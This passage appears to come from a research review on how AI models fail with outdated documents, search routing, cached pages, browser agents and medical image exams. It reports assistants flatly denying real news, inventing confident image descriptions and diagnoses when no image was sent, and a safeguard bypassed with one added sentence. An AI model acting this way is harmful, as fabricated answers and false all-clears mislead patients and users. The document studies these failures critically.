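In the opposite failure, the model starts with the right answer. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collects 317 reversals of official rules or advice: 100 in law, 87 in medicine, 70 in the policies of online platforms and 60 in software. For example, the US Supreme Court overruled its *Chevron* decision in 2024, ending four decades in which courts had deferred to federal agencies.

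The researchers first asked each question without a document. They then repeated the questions the model had answered correctly, this time with a document that supported the old answer. Each document was only about a line long and gave a year and the recommended approach from an official source. The poisoning rate is the share of the repeated questions that the model no longer answered correctly. The documents were accurate when written, so "poisoning" here does not involve an attacker.

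The wording around the document made a large difference. In the main comparison, two small models each answered about 50 medical questions under four conditions.

| How the prompt presented the old document | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| With its year only | 37% | 30% |
| Labelled "most current" | 61% | 34% |
| With its year, and an instruction to follow it over prior knowledge | 75% | 66% |
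| Labelled "most current", with the same instruction | 76% | 66% |

The two lower rows partly measure obedience, since a model told to follow a document over its own knowledge is doing what the user asked. The top row is better evidence of a failure, and 30–37% is still high. Ahmed and colleagues' claim that the "most current" label does not cause the effect holds for Llama but not for Qwen, where the label alone raised the rate from 37% to 61%.

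With both the label and the instruction, rates for four Qwen and Llama models ranged from 17% in software to 91% in medicine, both from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Larger models were not consistently safer. Without a document, GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions in every field correctly, but when given an outdated document, it got 74 of its 83 correct medical answers wrong. The same happened to 12 of 46 correct answers in law and 4 of 33 in software and platform policy.

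When the researchers gave the models current medical documents with the same instruction, the models corrected 97–100% of the answers they had previously got wrong. They followed the document they were given, whether or not it was current.

### Why "follow the retrieved text" is not enough

Walters and colleagues found that models kept an old value despite a newer page, and Ahmed and colleagues found that models gave up a current answer for an older page. The same model could do both, because how closely a model follows a text depends partly on how the text reads. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two earlier experiments that seem to disagree. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues swapped names in passages and found that models kept their original answer 47% of the time. In 2024, Xie and colleagues used fluent passages that argued for the wrong answer, and models followed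 the text 96% of the time. *Three Regimes* attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence. But how well a text is written doesn't show whether it is current, since a superseded official guideline is as well written as its replacement.

A developer could instruct a model always to prefer retrieved text. Suppose the model's own answer and a retrieved page disagree on 100 questions, one of the two is always right, and the page is right on 90. Following the page gives 10 wrong answers, and ignoring it gives 90. If the pages come from a company archive full of old manuals, they might be right on only 30 of the 100. Following them would then give 70 wrong answers, and ignoring them would give 30.

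The instruction therefore helps with recent changes but does harm when the documents are old. Ahmed and colleagues found that it roughly doubled the poisoning rate in the two small models. They did not measure how much it helps with current documents, because they tested those only with the instruction in place.

Real searches often return old and new pages together, and a model's preference for retrieved text does not determine which of them it will use. *HoH* (2025), a test built from facts that changed over time, found that outdated passages lowered accuracy even when current information was available. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026), two Qwen models became less accurate when an unrelated statement in the input was replaced with the outdated version of a fact, even though the input also contained the updated version. Every answer that this change made wrong gave the old value.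 The updates in that test were invented and the old values often matched common knowledge, so the training data and the old text often favoured the same wrong answer. Something similar can happen with a real fact that has only just changed.

### What dates on sources can do

Ahmed and colleagues used 50 of their reversals to test whether models can use the date to choose between old and new advice. They gave each model an old document twice, changing only the stated date of the question. The advice still applied on the first date but not on the second. They then calculated an applicability gap, which is how often the model gave the old answer while it was valid minus how often it did so afterwards. A model that always switched at the right time would score 1, and one that ignored the date would score 0.

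When the prompt gave only dates, the four models scored between 0.04 and 0.14. When it also stated when the advice stopped applying, the two large models scored between 0.94 and 1.00, and the two small models between 0.18 and 0.42.

The low scores with dates alone are understandable. A guideline from 2015 may still apply in 2026, and nothing in the prompt indicated that it had been replaced, so a model could switch correctly only if it had learned of the change in training. The high scores required little more than comparing two dates. Still, the experiment shows that stating the date when advice stopped applying helps more than giving its publication date, at least for a large model, because the model no longer has to work out whether the advice still applies.

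Ahmed and colleagues also intervened inside the two large models, which the Imperial College team did not do. They copied the internal numbers for the question's date from one prompt into the other, and the model's preferred answer changed to match. Copying the numbers for the document's own date had almost no effect. This is causal evidence that the models can use the question's date, but the test covered at most 20 questions per model, all chosen because the model already switched its answer at the right time.

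Another option is to filter the documents before the model receives them. In one test, each search covered one current document and two outdated ones, and a program scored them as follows:

score = 0.5 × similarity to the question + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the document contains explicit language about one rule replacing another

With correct dates, this lowered poisoning by 4.6–10.0 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o in law and medicine, but the rate stayed above 50% in every case. In a more idealised test with correct dates, a recency rule reduced poisoning to zero. When the dates were wrong, the scoring program never selected the current document.

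Models can also give dates too much weight. Fang, Tao and Chen (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, added invented publication dates to passages and had seven older models rank them by relevance. All seven moved the apparently newer passages up, in one case by 95 places, though the larger models did so less. A website could exploit this by changing the date on an old article. Always choosing the newest page has the same weakness, and it would also mean using a recent blog post instead of a more reliable drug label from last year.

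### Old copies of current pages

Even when a publisher has updated a page and dated it correctly, the model may receive an earlier copy. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) ran two test websites and recorded every request from AI search services between September and November 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reused stored copies of pages, including copies fetched for other customers. OpenAI's answers began to reflect changes about 30 minutes after the researchers edited a page, while Anthropic's and xAI's could remain outdated for a day or more. Even after OpenAI's software had fetched the new version, about 60% of the answers to follow-up questions were still outdated, and the researchers could only speculate about the cause.

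Answers about established websites also came from outdated copies. In tests on about 90 homepages that change often, Anthropic's service used a stored copy that was over an hour old for 65% of its answers, and for 7% the copy was over a week old. For public counters that rise every few seconds or minutes, Google's answers were almost always current, while OpenAI's were typically about an hour behind, xAI's about eight hours and Anthropic's about eleven.

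A delay of this length hardly matters for a drug label that changed months ago, but it can give the model an old share price or the uncorrected version of a news report. None of these services shows users the age of the copy, so they cannot easily notice the delay, though Anthropic reports the retrieval time to developers who use its programming interface. The model can also receive an incomplete copy of a current page. The OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI tools did not read text that a page adds through JavaScript, the code a browser runs to build parts of many pages, so a model can open the right page and miss a figure that any visitor would see.

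### Acting on an outdated page

A browser agent can make an unwanted purchase based on outdated information, because it takes several seconds to work out each step and the page may change before it clicks. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested ten open-source agents on nine pages built to change during that delay and on five real websites. In one test, an agent had to buy a ticket only if it cost $600 or less, and the price rose from $500 to $700 after the agent had read it. In others, the item sold out or an auction bid passed the user's limit. All ten agents failed every test in which a price, a stock level or similar information changed.

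A warning in the agent's instructions to watch for page changes made no measurable difference. Separate software that recorded changes while the agent was planning, and cancelled the action if it found any, did work. In one agent, it prevented every failure in 14 tests run ten times each and shortened the risky delay from roughly ten seconds to 0.13 seconds. However, harmless changes, such as a refreshed advertisement, can also stop the agent. *Web$hell* (2026), a system that lets agents read and operate websites, includes a narrower check. When an agent needs to reopen a page, the software checks the page's current content first and does not carry out the action if it cannot confirm that the requested button or field is there.

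Jiang, Liu and colleagues timed the changes on their own pages to fall within the delay, so their results show that agents can fail in this way but not how often they do. Research papers do not appear to document a real case of an agent buying, booking or filing something for a user because of an outdated page, though news reports or consumer complaints may contain one. A check just before the click would also miss errors from pages that were already outdated when the agent read them, such as last month's train timetable, because those pages did not change while the agent was planning.

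## Audits of public assistants: when they search and what they get wrong

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers decided whether a model had a search tool. But someone who opens ChatGPT or Copilot gets whatever default the company has set that day. Auditors test this public product by typing in questions as a customer would and checking the answers.

### How a product decides to search

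Assistants do not search for every question, because a search costs the company money and keeps the user waiting. The language model may choose whether to search, as in Kale's experiment, but in a consumer product other software can also affect the choice. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an article from Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, describes automated routing systems that select which tools to switch on based on a question's wording and context. The companies do not disclose how these systems work, and the rules probably differ between products and change often.

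Routing is difficult because the router must judge whether an answer may have changed before anything has looked it up. The question "Who is the Pope?" is worded the same whether the pope has reigned for twelve years or died last month. If the router searches whenever there is doubt, the company pays for many needless searches. Cutting back to save money leaves some users with outdated answers and no sign that a search was needed.

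### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026, US forces attacked Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, Brian Barrett, executive editor of the magazine *Wired*, asked several assistants about it. ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen" and said the United States had not invaded Venezuela. Perplexity answered that no credible reporting supported the premise, that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025", and that claims to the contrary probably came from misinformation. The AI critic Gary Marcus wrote in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's assistant did not make the mistake.

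*Wired* called the errors expected behaviour and attributed them to the models' knowledge cutoffs (September 2024 for the version of ChatGPT it used). The Tow Center disagreed and blamed inconsistent decisions about when to search. When its researchers gave ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, this time it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is very unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the cutoff alone cannot explain the first answer. The Tow Center argued that a product advertised as having live search is defective if it fails to search when asked a plain question about current events.

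The Tow Center is right about the cutoff, but its repeat is weak evidence about routing. By 5 January, ChatGPT had two more days of news coverage to find, and OpenAI may have changed something in the meantime. ChatGPT may also have searched on the first day and found only older pages, though the answers from Claude and Google suggest that the news was already available. The comparison also rests on one question, asked once on each occasion. If ChatGPT searched for such a question 70% of the time, at random, and answered correctly only when it did, one of two attempts would be right and the other wrong 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), even if nothing had changed in between. That would be the inconsistency the Tow Center suspected, but showing it would have taken a few dozen repeats on the same morning.

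Perplexity spokesperson Jesse Dwyer told *Wired* that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and therefore used less computing power on the answer. Extraordinary news may be especially hard to route correctly, because a true report of a president's overnight capture looks a lot like a hoax.

The two sides are partly discussing different systems, since *Wired*'s explanation fits a model working from its training data, while the Tow Center was judging the configuration that the company sells. The companies also made different promises. OpenAI advertises that ChatGPT will choose whether to search based on the question, which leaves room for a wrong choice. Perplexity promises content from the web in real time, so the charge of a defect is stronger against Perplexity. Neither explanation excuses the flat denials, because a model without search can still answer that it has no information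 about recent weeks. ChatGPT and Perplexity instead told a well-informed user that he was mistaken.

### Fifteen assistants and 44 changed facts

Search Engine World's *AI Invented Zero Changes and Missed 242 Real Ones* reports an informal test from early July 2026 that covers many more products. The test put the same 50 questions to 15 assistants in their default consumer settings, once in German and once in English. The answers to 44 of the questions had recently changed, for instance because of a new office-holder, tax rule, price or product. The other six were controls whose answers had not changed, such as the US federal minimum wage, which is still $7.25. One control was a trap, because a recommendation to raise Germany's household broadcasting fee from €18.36 to €18.94 had been widely discussed but never became law.

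The assistants gave 242 outdated or wrong answers, all to questions about changed facts. The author divides this by all 1,500 answers and reports an error rate of 16%. But 180 of the 1,500 answers were to control questions, so the error rate on changed facts is 242 of about 1,320, or 18%. The last column of the table shows the corrected rate for each assistant.

| Assistant | Outdated or wrong, of 100 answers | Share of its 88 answers on changed facts |
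|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0 | 0% |
| Meta AI, DeepSeek | 3 each | 3% |
| Grok, Kimi, Manus | 7 each | 8% |
| ChatGPT | 8 | 9% |
| Qwen | 10 | 11% |
| Gemini | 16 | 18% |
| Google AI Mode | 20 | 23% |
| Perplexity, Sakana | 21 each | 24% |
| Mistral | 30 | 34% |
| ERNIE | 37 | 42% |
| Copilot | 52 | 59% |

Copilot, ERNIE and Mistral account for almost half of the errors, so the 18% figure doesn't describe any one product well. The figure also depends on the choice of questions. The hardest question was about the current version of Android, and 18 of the 30 answers were outdated.

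Across 195 control answers, including some from a partial rerun, no assistant claimed a change that had not happened. The controls are a weak test, however, because an assistant that never searches and repeats its training data would pass nearly all of them. The broadcasting fee did test assistants that search, but it was only one question. Not all the errors were old values. Perplexity gave Germany's basic tax allowance as €12,816, which matches neither the 2025 figure nor the 2026 one.

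Many of the outdated answers included a current date. Mistral put the Deutschlandticket, a monthly public transport pass, at €49 "in 2026", but that was the 2024 price and the pass now costs €63. Qwen, answering in German, called the iPhone 16 Apple's current model as of July 2026, ten months after the iPhone 17 came out.

Readers could catch some of these errors by opening the sources, but it is unclear how many do. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports Reuters Institute survey figures for 2026, in which 4% of respondents said they always or often click from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19% for search engines. But only about a tenth of people use chatbots for news in a given week, so the low figure among all respondents does not show that chatbot users ignore the links.

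The write-up of the July test attributes the scores to search: assistants that visibly searched on every question stayed current, and those that relied on stored knowledge did not. Copilot, the worst performer, does not fit this explanation, because it visibly ran searches and still got more than half of the changed facts wrong. Its failures look more like those in the experiments of Kale and of Walters and colleagues, where models searched with a poor query, or found the current value and gave the old one. An audit cannot show which of these happened.

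One person ran and scored this test, which was published on a search-marketing site that advises companies on how to appear in AI answers. The author asks readers to treat the counts as rough indications. A gap of three or four errors between two assistants means little. The gap between Copilot and most of the others is too wide to be explained by scoring mistakes, but it applies only to these questions in one week of July.

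### What 22 broadcasters found

An older and more careful audit, EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC ran it with public broadcasters in 18 countries. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 organisations put the same 30 questions to the assistants in 14 languages. The questions came from audiences' real searches. 271 journalists rated the answers without being told which assistant had produced them.

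Of 2,709 answers, 45% had at least one significant issue. The most common was sourcing (31%), where an answer cited nothing or cited a page that did not support it. Accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%) followed. Gemini had a significant issue in 76% of its answers, about twice the rate of the others, mostly because of its sourcing. All four assistants had significant accuracy issues in between 18% and 22% of their answers.

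The EBU calls outdated information one of the most common problems but doesn't report its share separately, because the journalists rated accuracy as a whole. The 20% also includes misquotations. Without those, the counts in the appendix add up to 464 answers with significant factual errors, or 17%. That is roughly the upper limit for seriously outdated answers, though journalists may have marked a few of them under context instead.

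When asked "Who is the Pope?" in the last days of May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis to at least one broadcaster, although he had died on 21 April and Leo XIV had succeeded him in May. The three failures seem to differ. Gemini gave no source and referred the user to the broadcaster's website, which suggests that it had not searched. ChatGPT cited a Wikipedia page about the Finnish broadcaster Yle, which does not mention popes. Copilot cited Francis's Wikipedia page and gave the date of his death, so it had the evidence but did not use it.

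The assistants had the most trouble with stories that were still changing. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant issues in 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. ChatGPT still named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor, and when asked who had won Portugal's election, Copilot described the 2024 election instead of the one held a month before the question.

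The audit differed from ordinary use in two ways. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and the broadcasters switched off the technical blocks that normally keep AI companies out of their sites. Removing the blocks gave the assistants more to read than usual, but the request may have narrowed their searches by steering them towards one publisher's archive. When the BBC asked about bird flu, Copilot relied on a BBC article from 2006 and reported that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford.

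The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, so its own results can be compared over six months. The share of answers with any significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, which is more than chance would produce with 362 and 237 answers. Significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which chance could explain. The questions may also have become easier, because coordinating 22 organisations meant choosing questions further in advance, so fewer were about breaking news.

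There seems to have been no later round. The broadcasters were still campaigning with the 2025 figures in July 2026 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). Polskie Badania Czytelnictwa, a readership research organisation, replicated the study in Poland and presented its results in January 2026. Markowska (2026), in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*, describes them as similar to the international results.

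### Finding an article from its own words

Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports an earlier audit, which the Tow Center ran in February 2025, when several of these search products were new. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave eight AI search tools an excerpt from each article, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

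The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Perplexity did best, with 37% wrong, and Grok 3 did worst, with 94%. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, used hedging language in only 15 answers and never declined to answer. Copilot declined more often than it answered. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave more correct answers than the free versions, but also more wrong ones, because they declined less often.

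These figures are a baseline for how well the tools find and cite a source, not for whether they give current facts, so the difference between the 60% and the 18% from July 2026 does not measure progress. Some publishers had also blocked the tools from their sites, so in some cases the best available response was to admit failure. The more useful finding is that the tools rarely did so. The EBU found the same pattern in 2025, when the assistants refused to answer only 0.5% of all its questions.

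### What audits add and what they leave open

Audits can catch errors that a test through a programming interface will miss. In the BBC news experiment, with search on, Gemini 3 Flash beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 by about five points. In the July audit the order was reversed, with 16 errors for Gemini and none for Claude. The questions differed and the models may have too, so we can't draw conclusions about either company from the reversal. But a model that does well when it searches can still do badly in a product that often answers without searching, and only a test of the product with its default settings will reveal that.

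The cause of an error is harder to establish from outside. The auditor sees the answer, the links and perhaps a notice that a search is running, but not the search query, the text it returned or the router's decision about whether to search. Auditors could ask each question twice, once with the default settings and once with an explicit request to search. If the errors disappeared in the second set, routing would be the likely cause.

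Most of these audits also asked each question only once per assistant and language. In the July test, ChatGPT correctly gave the tax rate on German restaurant meals as 7% when asked in German, but gave the outdated 19% when asked in English. The author attributes the difference to language, but it could equally be variation between attempts, which would also appear within the same language. The Tow Center says that rerunning its 2025 test would probably produce different outputs. Averages over hundreds of questions vary less than single answers do, but a striking example, such as the Maduro denial, may be a common failure or a rare one.

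Auditors often do not know which model they tested. During the EBU study, the free version of ChatGPT ran GPT-4o by default and Gemini's ran Gemini 2.5 Flash, while Copilot and Perplexity offered users no choice of model. By 16 October 2025, five days before the study came out, OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o as the default with a version of GPT-5.

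## Image and file input: exams that leave images out and tests that take them away

Studies that give language models medical exams usually name the exact model, but some change the exam. Licensing exams include X-rays, electrocardiograms and photographs of skin, which researchers have to leave out if a model accepts only text. The score then reflects a text-only configuration on a shortened exam, even if the paper reports that the model passed.

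### Exams without the pictures

In *The performance of large language models in intercollegiate Membership of the Royal College of Surgeons*, Chan, Dong and Angelini (2024) report testing GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard in May 2023 on 300 mock questions from a commercial question bank. The questions were for the first part of the College's membership exam, which British doctors must pass before higher surgical training. The researchers left out questions with images because GPT-3.5 accepted only text, and they do not state how many they excluded. Excluding them was reasonable at the time, since ChatGPT did not yet accept images.

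GPT-4 answered 215 questions correctly, five more than the pass mark of 210. GPT-3.5 got 202 and Bard 197, so both failed. If seven of the 300 questions had contained images and GPT-4 had answered them all wrong, it would have scored just under 210, assuming the same 71.7% accuracy on the other 293.

Suppose an exam with more pictures has 400 questions, 100 of them with images, and a pass mark of 70%. A model answers 255 of the 300 text questions correctly, and the researchers report a score of 85%. If they counted the image questions as wrong, the score would be 255 out of 400, or 63.75%, which is below the pass mark.

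That is the harshest way to count, because a model can guess. With five options per question, blind guessing would add about 20 correct answers and bring the score to 68.75%, still a fail. If the model could work out half of the image questions from their text alone, it would reach 76.25% and pass. The 85% is compatible with all of these outcomes, and readers can't work out the range without knowing how many questions are missing.

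It is hard to find out how often researchers report such exclusions. Kasagga, Sapkota and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of ChatGPT and Large Language Models on Medical Licensing Exams Worldwide*, combined 120 evaluations from 41 studies and found that 13 of 16 models scored above 60%, their reference pass mark. They recorded the number and source of each study's questions, but not whether the researchers had removed questions with images. Their check for bias marked down twelve studies for using fewer than 200 questions, but had no penalty for leaving out a whole type of question.

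Their table of studies lists two from 2023 with 254 and 292 questions from the Japanese medical licensing exam, which has had 400 questions a year since 2018. The table gives no reason for the lower numbers, but leaving out questions with images would explain the 292 quite well, since the 2025 exam had 298 questions without images.

By 2025, the leading models accepted images, and researchers could use almost the whole exam. Liu, Okuhara and colleagues (2026), in *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, gave four models 793 of the 800 questions from the Japanese exams of 2019 and 2025, including 203 with images. They dropped four invalid questions and three whose images were not public. To keep the models from finding answers online, they switched off web search for three models and told Grok-4 not to use it. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 97.2% correctly, GPT-5 96.3%, Claude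 Opus 4.1 96.1% and Grok-4 95.6%.

All four models did slightly worse on the image questions (91.1–96.1% correct) than on the rest (97.1–97.6%). The difference was larger than chance would explain for every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the models misread an X-ray or CT scan, they had often confused left and right.

Grok-4 at first refused six questions whose images showed faces, genitals or other identifiable parts of the body. It answered them after the researchers added that the question came from the medical licensing exam. Counting the refusals as wrong could have lowered Grok-4's overall score to 94.8%, below the 95% that Liu and colleagues treat as the minimum for a dependable teaching tool. A text-only exam would not have triggered this safeguard or shown how easily one sentence got around it.

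These results support a claim about the exam much better than the 2023 test does. But Liu and colleagues did not run the image questions without their images, so their results cannot show how much of the 91–96% depended on the images.

### Answers about pictures that never arrived

If someone asks about an X-ray and forgets to attach it, a good assistant will ask for it. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this. They wrote 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories, from brain scans to number plates, and sent every question without an image. GPT-5 then checked each reply for any sign of uncertainty or mention that the image was missing. The researchers counted a reply with neither as a "mirage", their term for a confident description of an image that does not exist.

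The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas number plate, BYR 3342. When asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, both in textbook detail.

The mirage rate depends heavily on the setup. Image tests often instruct the model to base its statements on the visual evidence. Adding this instruction raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models, even though there was no image. Models noticed the missing image more often in the companies' own chat apps than through the programming interfaces, but this advantage largely disappeared when the message included the words "Number of attachments: 1". A single automated judge, GPT-5, assessed the replies, and any reply it did not flag counted as a mirage.

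The practical danger is a failed upload. An app may register an attachment and then lose the file, or one program in a chain may drop the image before passing on the question. To see what a patient might then be told, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each. They told the model that one image was attached, but attached none. Diagnoses of disease outnumbered "normal" results and refusals combined, and the common ones included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs emergency treatment.

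A false all-clear is at least as dangerous as a false diagnosis. In one case where a chest X-ray was missing, GPT-5 still wrote a report in the standard radiology format, describing clear lungs and no acute abnormality. A worried patient is more likely to question a diagnosis of melanoma than a normal result. The pharmacist with the drug box faces a milder version of this problem, since an assistant that never received her photograph could still give her a plausible strength and expiry date.

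Asadi and colleagues did not measure how often uploads fail, so their results do not show how large the risk is to an ordinary user. Ordinary software can avoid much of that risk without a better model. It can check that an image file has arrived and opened correctly before sending the question, and stop with an error message if not.

### The mirage score

Asadi and colleagues next gave four models the questions from six standard image tests, three medical and three general, once with the images or video frames and once without. The *mirage score* is a model's accuracy without the images divided by its accuracy with them. The models' average mirage scores were between 70% and 80%, and the averages for individual tests ranged from 60% to 99%.

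This formula doesn't correct for guessing. Suppose a model gets 60% of four-option questions right with the images and 48% without. Its mirage score is 48/60, or 80%. But random guessing would get 25%, so the model is 35 points above chance with the images and 23 points above chance without them. Corrected for guessing, its score is 23/35, or 66%.

The distortion is worst for yes-or-no questions, the only kind in VQA-RAD, one of the three medical tests. A model that scored 75% with the images and guessed at random without them would have a mirage score of 67%, even though all of its accuracy above chance came from the images.

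The paper gives enough figures to make the correction for three models on three of the tests. The last column below allows for guessing among four options on MMMU-Pro, a test of university subjects, and among five on the two medical tests.

| Test | Model | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
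| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 73% | 57% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 35% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% | 57% |
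| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |

The corrected shares range from a quarter to just under two thirds. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy with images on all three tests and the lowest without them, so it depended most on the images. Its figures do not fit the paper's claim that every model scored more points without images than it gained from adding them. On MicroVQA, for instance, it scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them. The counts may come from a separate run, but the claim looks too strong.

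The basic finding still holds after the correction, since every model scored well above chance without images. Some of that accuracy may come from memorization, because the tests are public and their questions may have been in the training data. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images rose when the prompt named the test, which is also consistent with memorization.

GPT-5.1 usually scored lower when the prompt said that the image was missing and asked for a best guess than when the image was left out without comment. With the announcement, it scored lower in 23 of the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro and higher in five. Asadi and colleagues suspect that the model works in two different ways, one cautious and one in which it acts as if it had the image. But they did not examine the model's internals, and the added wording may just have led it to approach the questions differently. Either way, a test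 that announces the missing image may underestimate how many questions a model can answer from the text alone.

A model that cannot accept images ranked first on ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only Qwen model, with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 of the test's public practice questions without the images. On questions not used in training, it beat every leading multimodal model and outscored radiologists by more than ten percentage points on average.

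The small model was trained on 100,000 questions of the same kind and learned which wordings go with which answers, so its result does not mean that it knew more radiology. If a model can beat radiologists on ReXVQA without an X-ray, a multimodal model's win over radiologists on the same questions is not evidence that it reads X-rays well.

The proposed remedy is to delete every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. With three models, this removed 74–77% of each test in the table, in good part because of lucky guesses. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one will be right on 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³), so the method would discard about half of a test even if every question required the image.

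The cleaning also leaves an unusually hard set of questions. With the images, GPT-5.1 answered only 15.4% of the remaining MicroVQA questions correctly, below the 20% expected from guessing. The cleaning had removed every question that GPT-5.1 answered correctly from the text alone, so any answer that stayed the same when the image was added was wrong. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that the new scores are useful only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

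### Exams with and without their images

Two exam studies from 2026 tested models with and without the images, a comparison that Liu and colleagues did not make. On questions with images, including them raised the best model's score by 34 points in one study and about 11 points in the other. In *Performance of Cloud-Hosted Large Vision-Language Models on the Japanese National Examination*, Murakami, Matsuzawa and colleagues (2026) used 800 questions from four years of Japan's national exam for laboratory technicians. The table covers the 130 questions with images, which each model answered three times in each condition.

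| Model | With image | Without image | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.2% | 52.1% | +34.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.2% | 49.2% | +30.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 42.6% | 24.1% | +18.5 |
| GPT-4o | 56.9% | 46.2% | +10.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.5% | 37.2% | +3.3 |
| Neva-22B | 15.1% | 30.8% | −15.6 |

GPT-5's mirage score would be 60%, or about half after allowing for guessing. GPT-4o's would be 81%, mainly because it gained little from the image. A high mirage score can therefore result from obvious clues in the test's text or from a model that reads images badly, and the score alone does not show which.

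GPT-5 scored 93.9% on the whole exam with the images and 88.2% without them, both well above the pass mark of 60%. A hospital that accidentally bought a text-only configuration could not tell from a score of 88% that anything was wrong, even though the model would be getting nearly half of the image questions wrong. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain these scores, because the results were similar on the 2025 exam, which came out after the models' knowledge cutoffs.

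*Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (Pokrywka, Grzybowski and colleagues, 2026) used 286 image questions from the exams that Polish doctors and dentists take to become specialists. It classified 15 as answerable from the text alone, 131 as needing both the image and the text, and 140 as depending mainly on the image. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 73.6% of those 140 correctly with the image and 54.3% without it. On the other 146, the image raised its accuracy only from 80.8% to 84.3%. Over all 286 questions, its mirage score would be about 86%, above the 70–80% that models averaged in *Mirage*.

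A score of 54.3% is high for five-option questions whose text supposedly contains little clinical information. One published example suggests how a model can answer without the image. The question shows a CT scan of an injured patient's head and asks which of five statements about the bleeding is false. Four statements describe bleeding between the skull and the brain's outer lining, and the fifth describes bleeding in a different place. Anyone who knows both conditions can pick the odd one out without seeing the scan or even the question. On a separate set of text questions, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the right option 42.9% of the time when it received only the five options.

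Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, tested such clues by editing them out. Exam writers often make the correct option longer and more specific than the wrong ones. In 306 questions with this flaw, they reworded the options to remove the difference in length while keeping the medical content and the correct answer the same. Accuracy fell by 6.6 points. It fell by 3.5 points when they reworded wrong options that stood out because of words such as "always" or "never". This is good evidence that models use the form of the options, because the edits changed little else, though the rewording may also have made some wrong options more plausible.

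Across 7,706 questions from six medical tests, 13 configurations of open models averaged 62.6% with the images, question text and answer options, 54.0% without the images, and 29.7% with only the answer options. Wang and colleagues then built a cleaner set of 1,000 questions, on which accuracy without the images was only 5.2%. That is far below chance, probably for the same reason as with the cleaned MicroVQA. The researchers chose questions partly because they required the image, so the selection itself lowers the score without it to some extent. The score therefore does not measure how many clues remain for a model that was not used in the selection.

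### Giving the model the wrong image

A model that receives no image may refuse, guess or answer as if it had one, and each of these produces a different score. Giving the model a wrong image avoids this problem because it still has an image to work from, and its answer should change if it depends on the image.

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, applied this test to eight freely downloadable systems. They asked 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, most of them about whether a given finding was present. They then repeated the questions about findings with another patient's X-ray, once with an X-ray for which the correct answer was the same and once with one for which it was the opposite. A model that reads X-rays well should keep its answer in the first case and change it in the second.

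The table shows how many originally correct answers changed. Its last column gives balanced accuracy on the questions that require the image. Balanced accuracy is the average of a system's accuracy on "yes" questions and its accuracy on "no" questions, so a system that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

| System | Changed, same correct answer | Changed, opposite correct answer | Balanced accuracy |
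|---|---|---|---|
| Image-only classifier | 17.7% | 59.5% | 66.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% | 63.4% |
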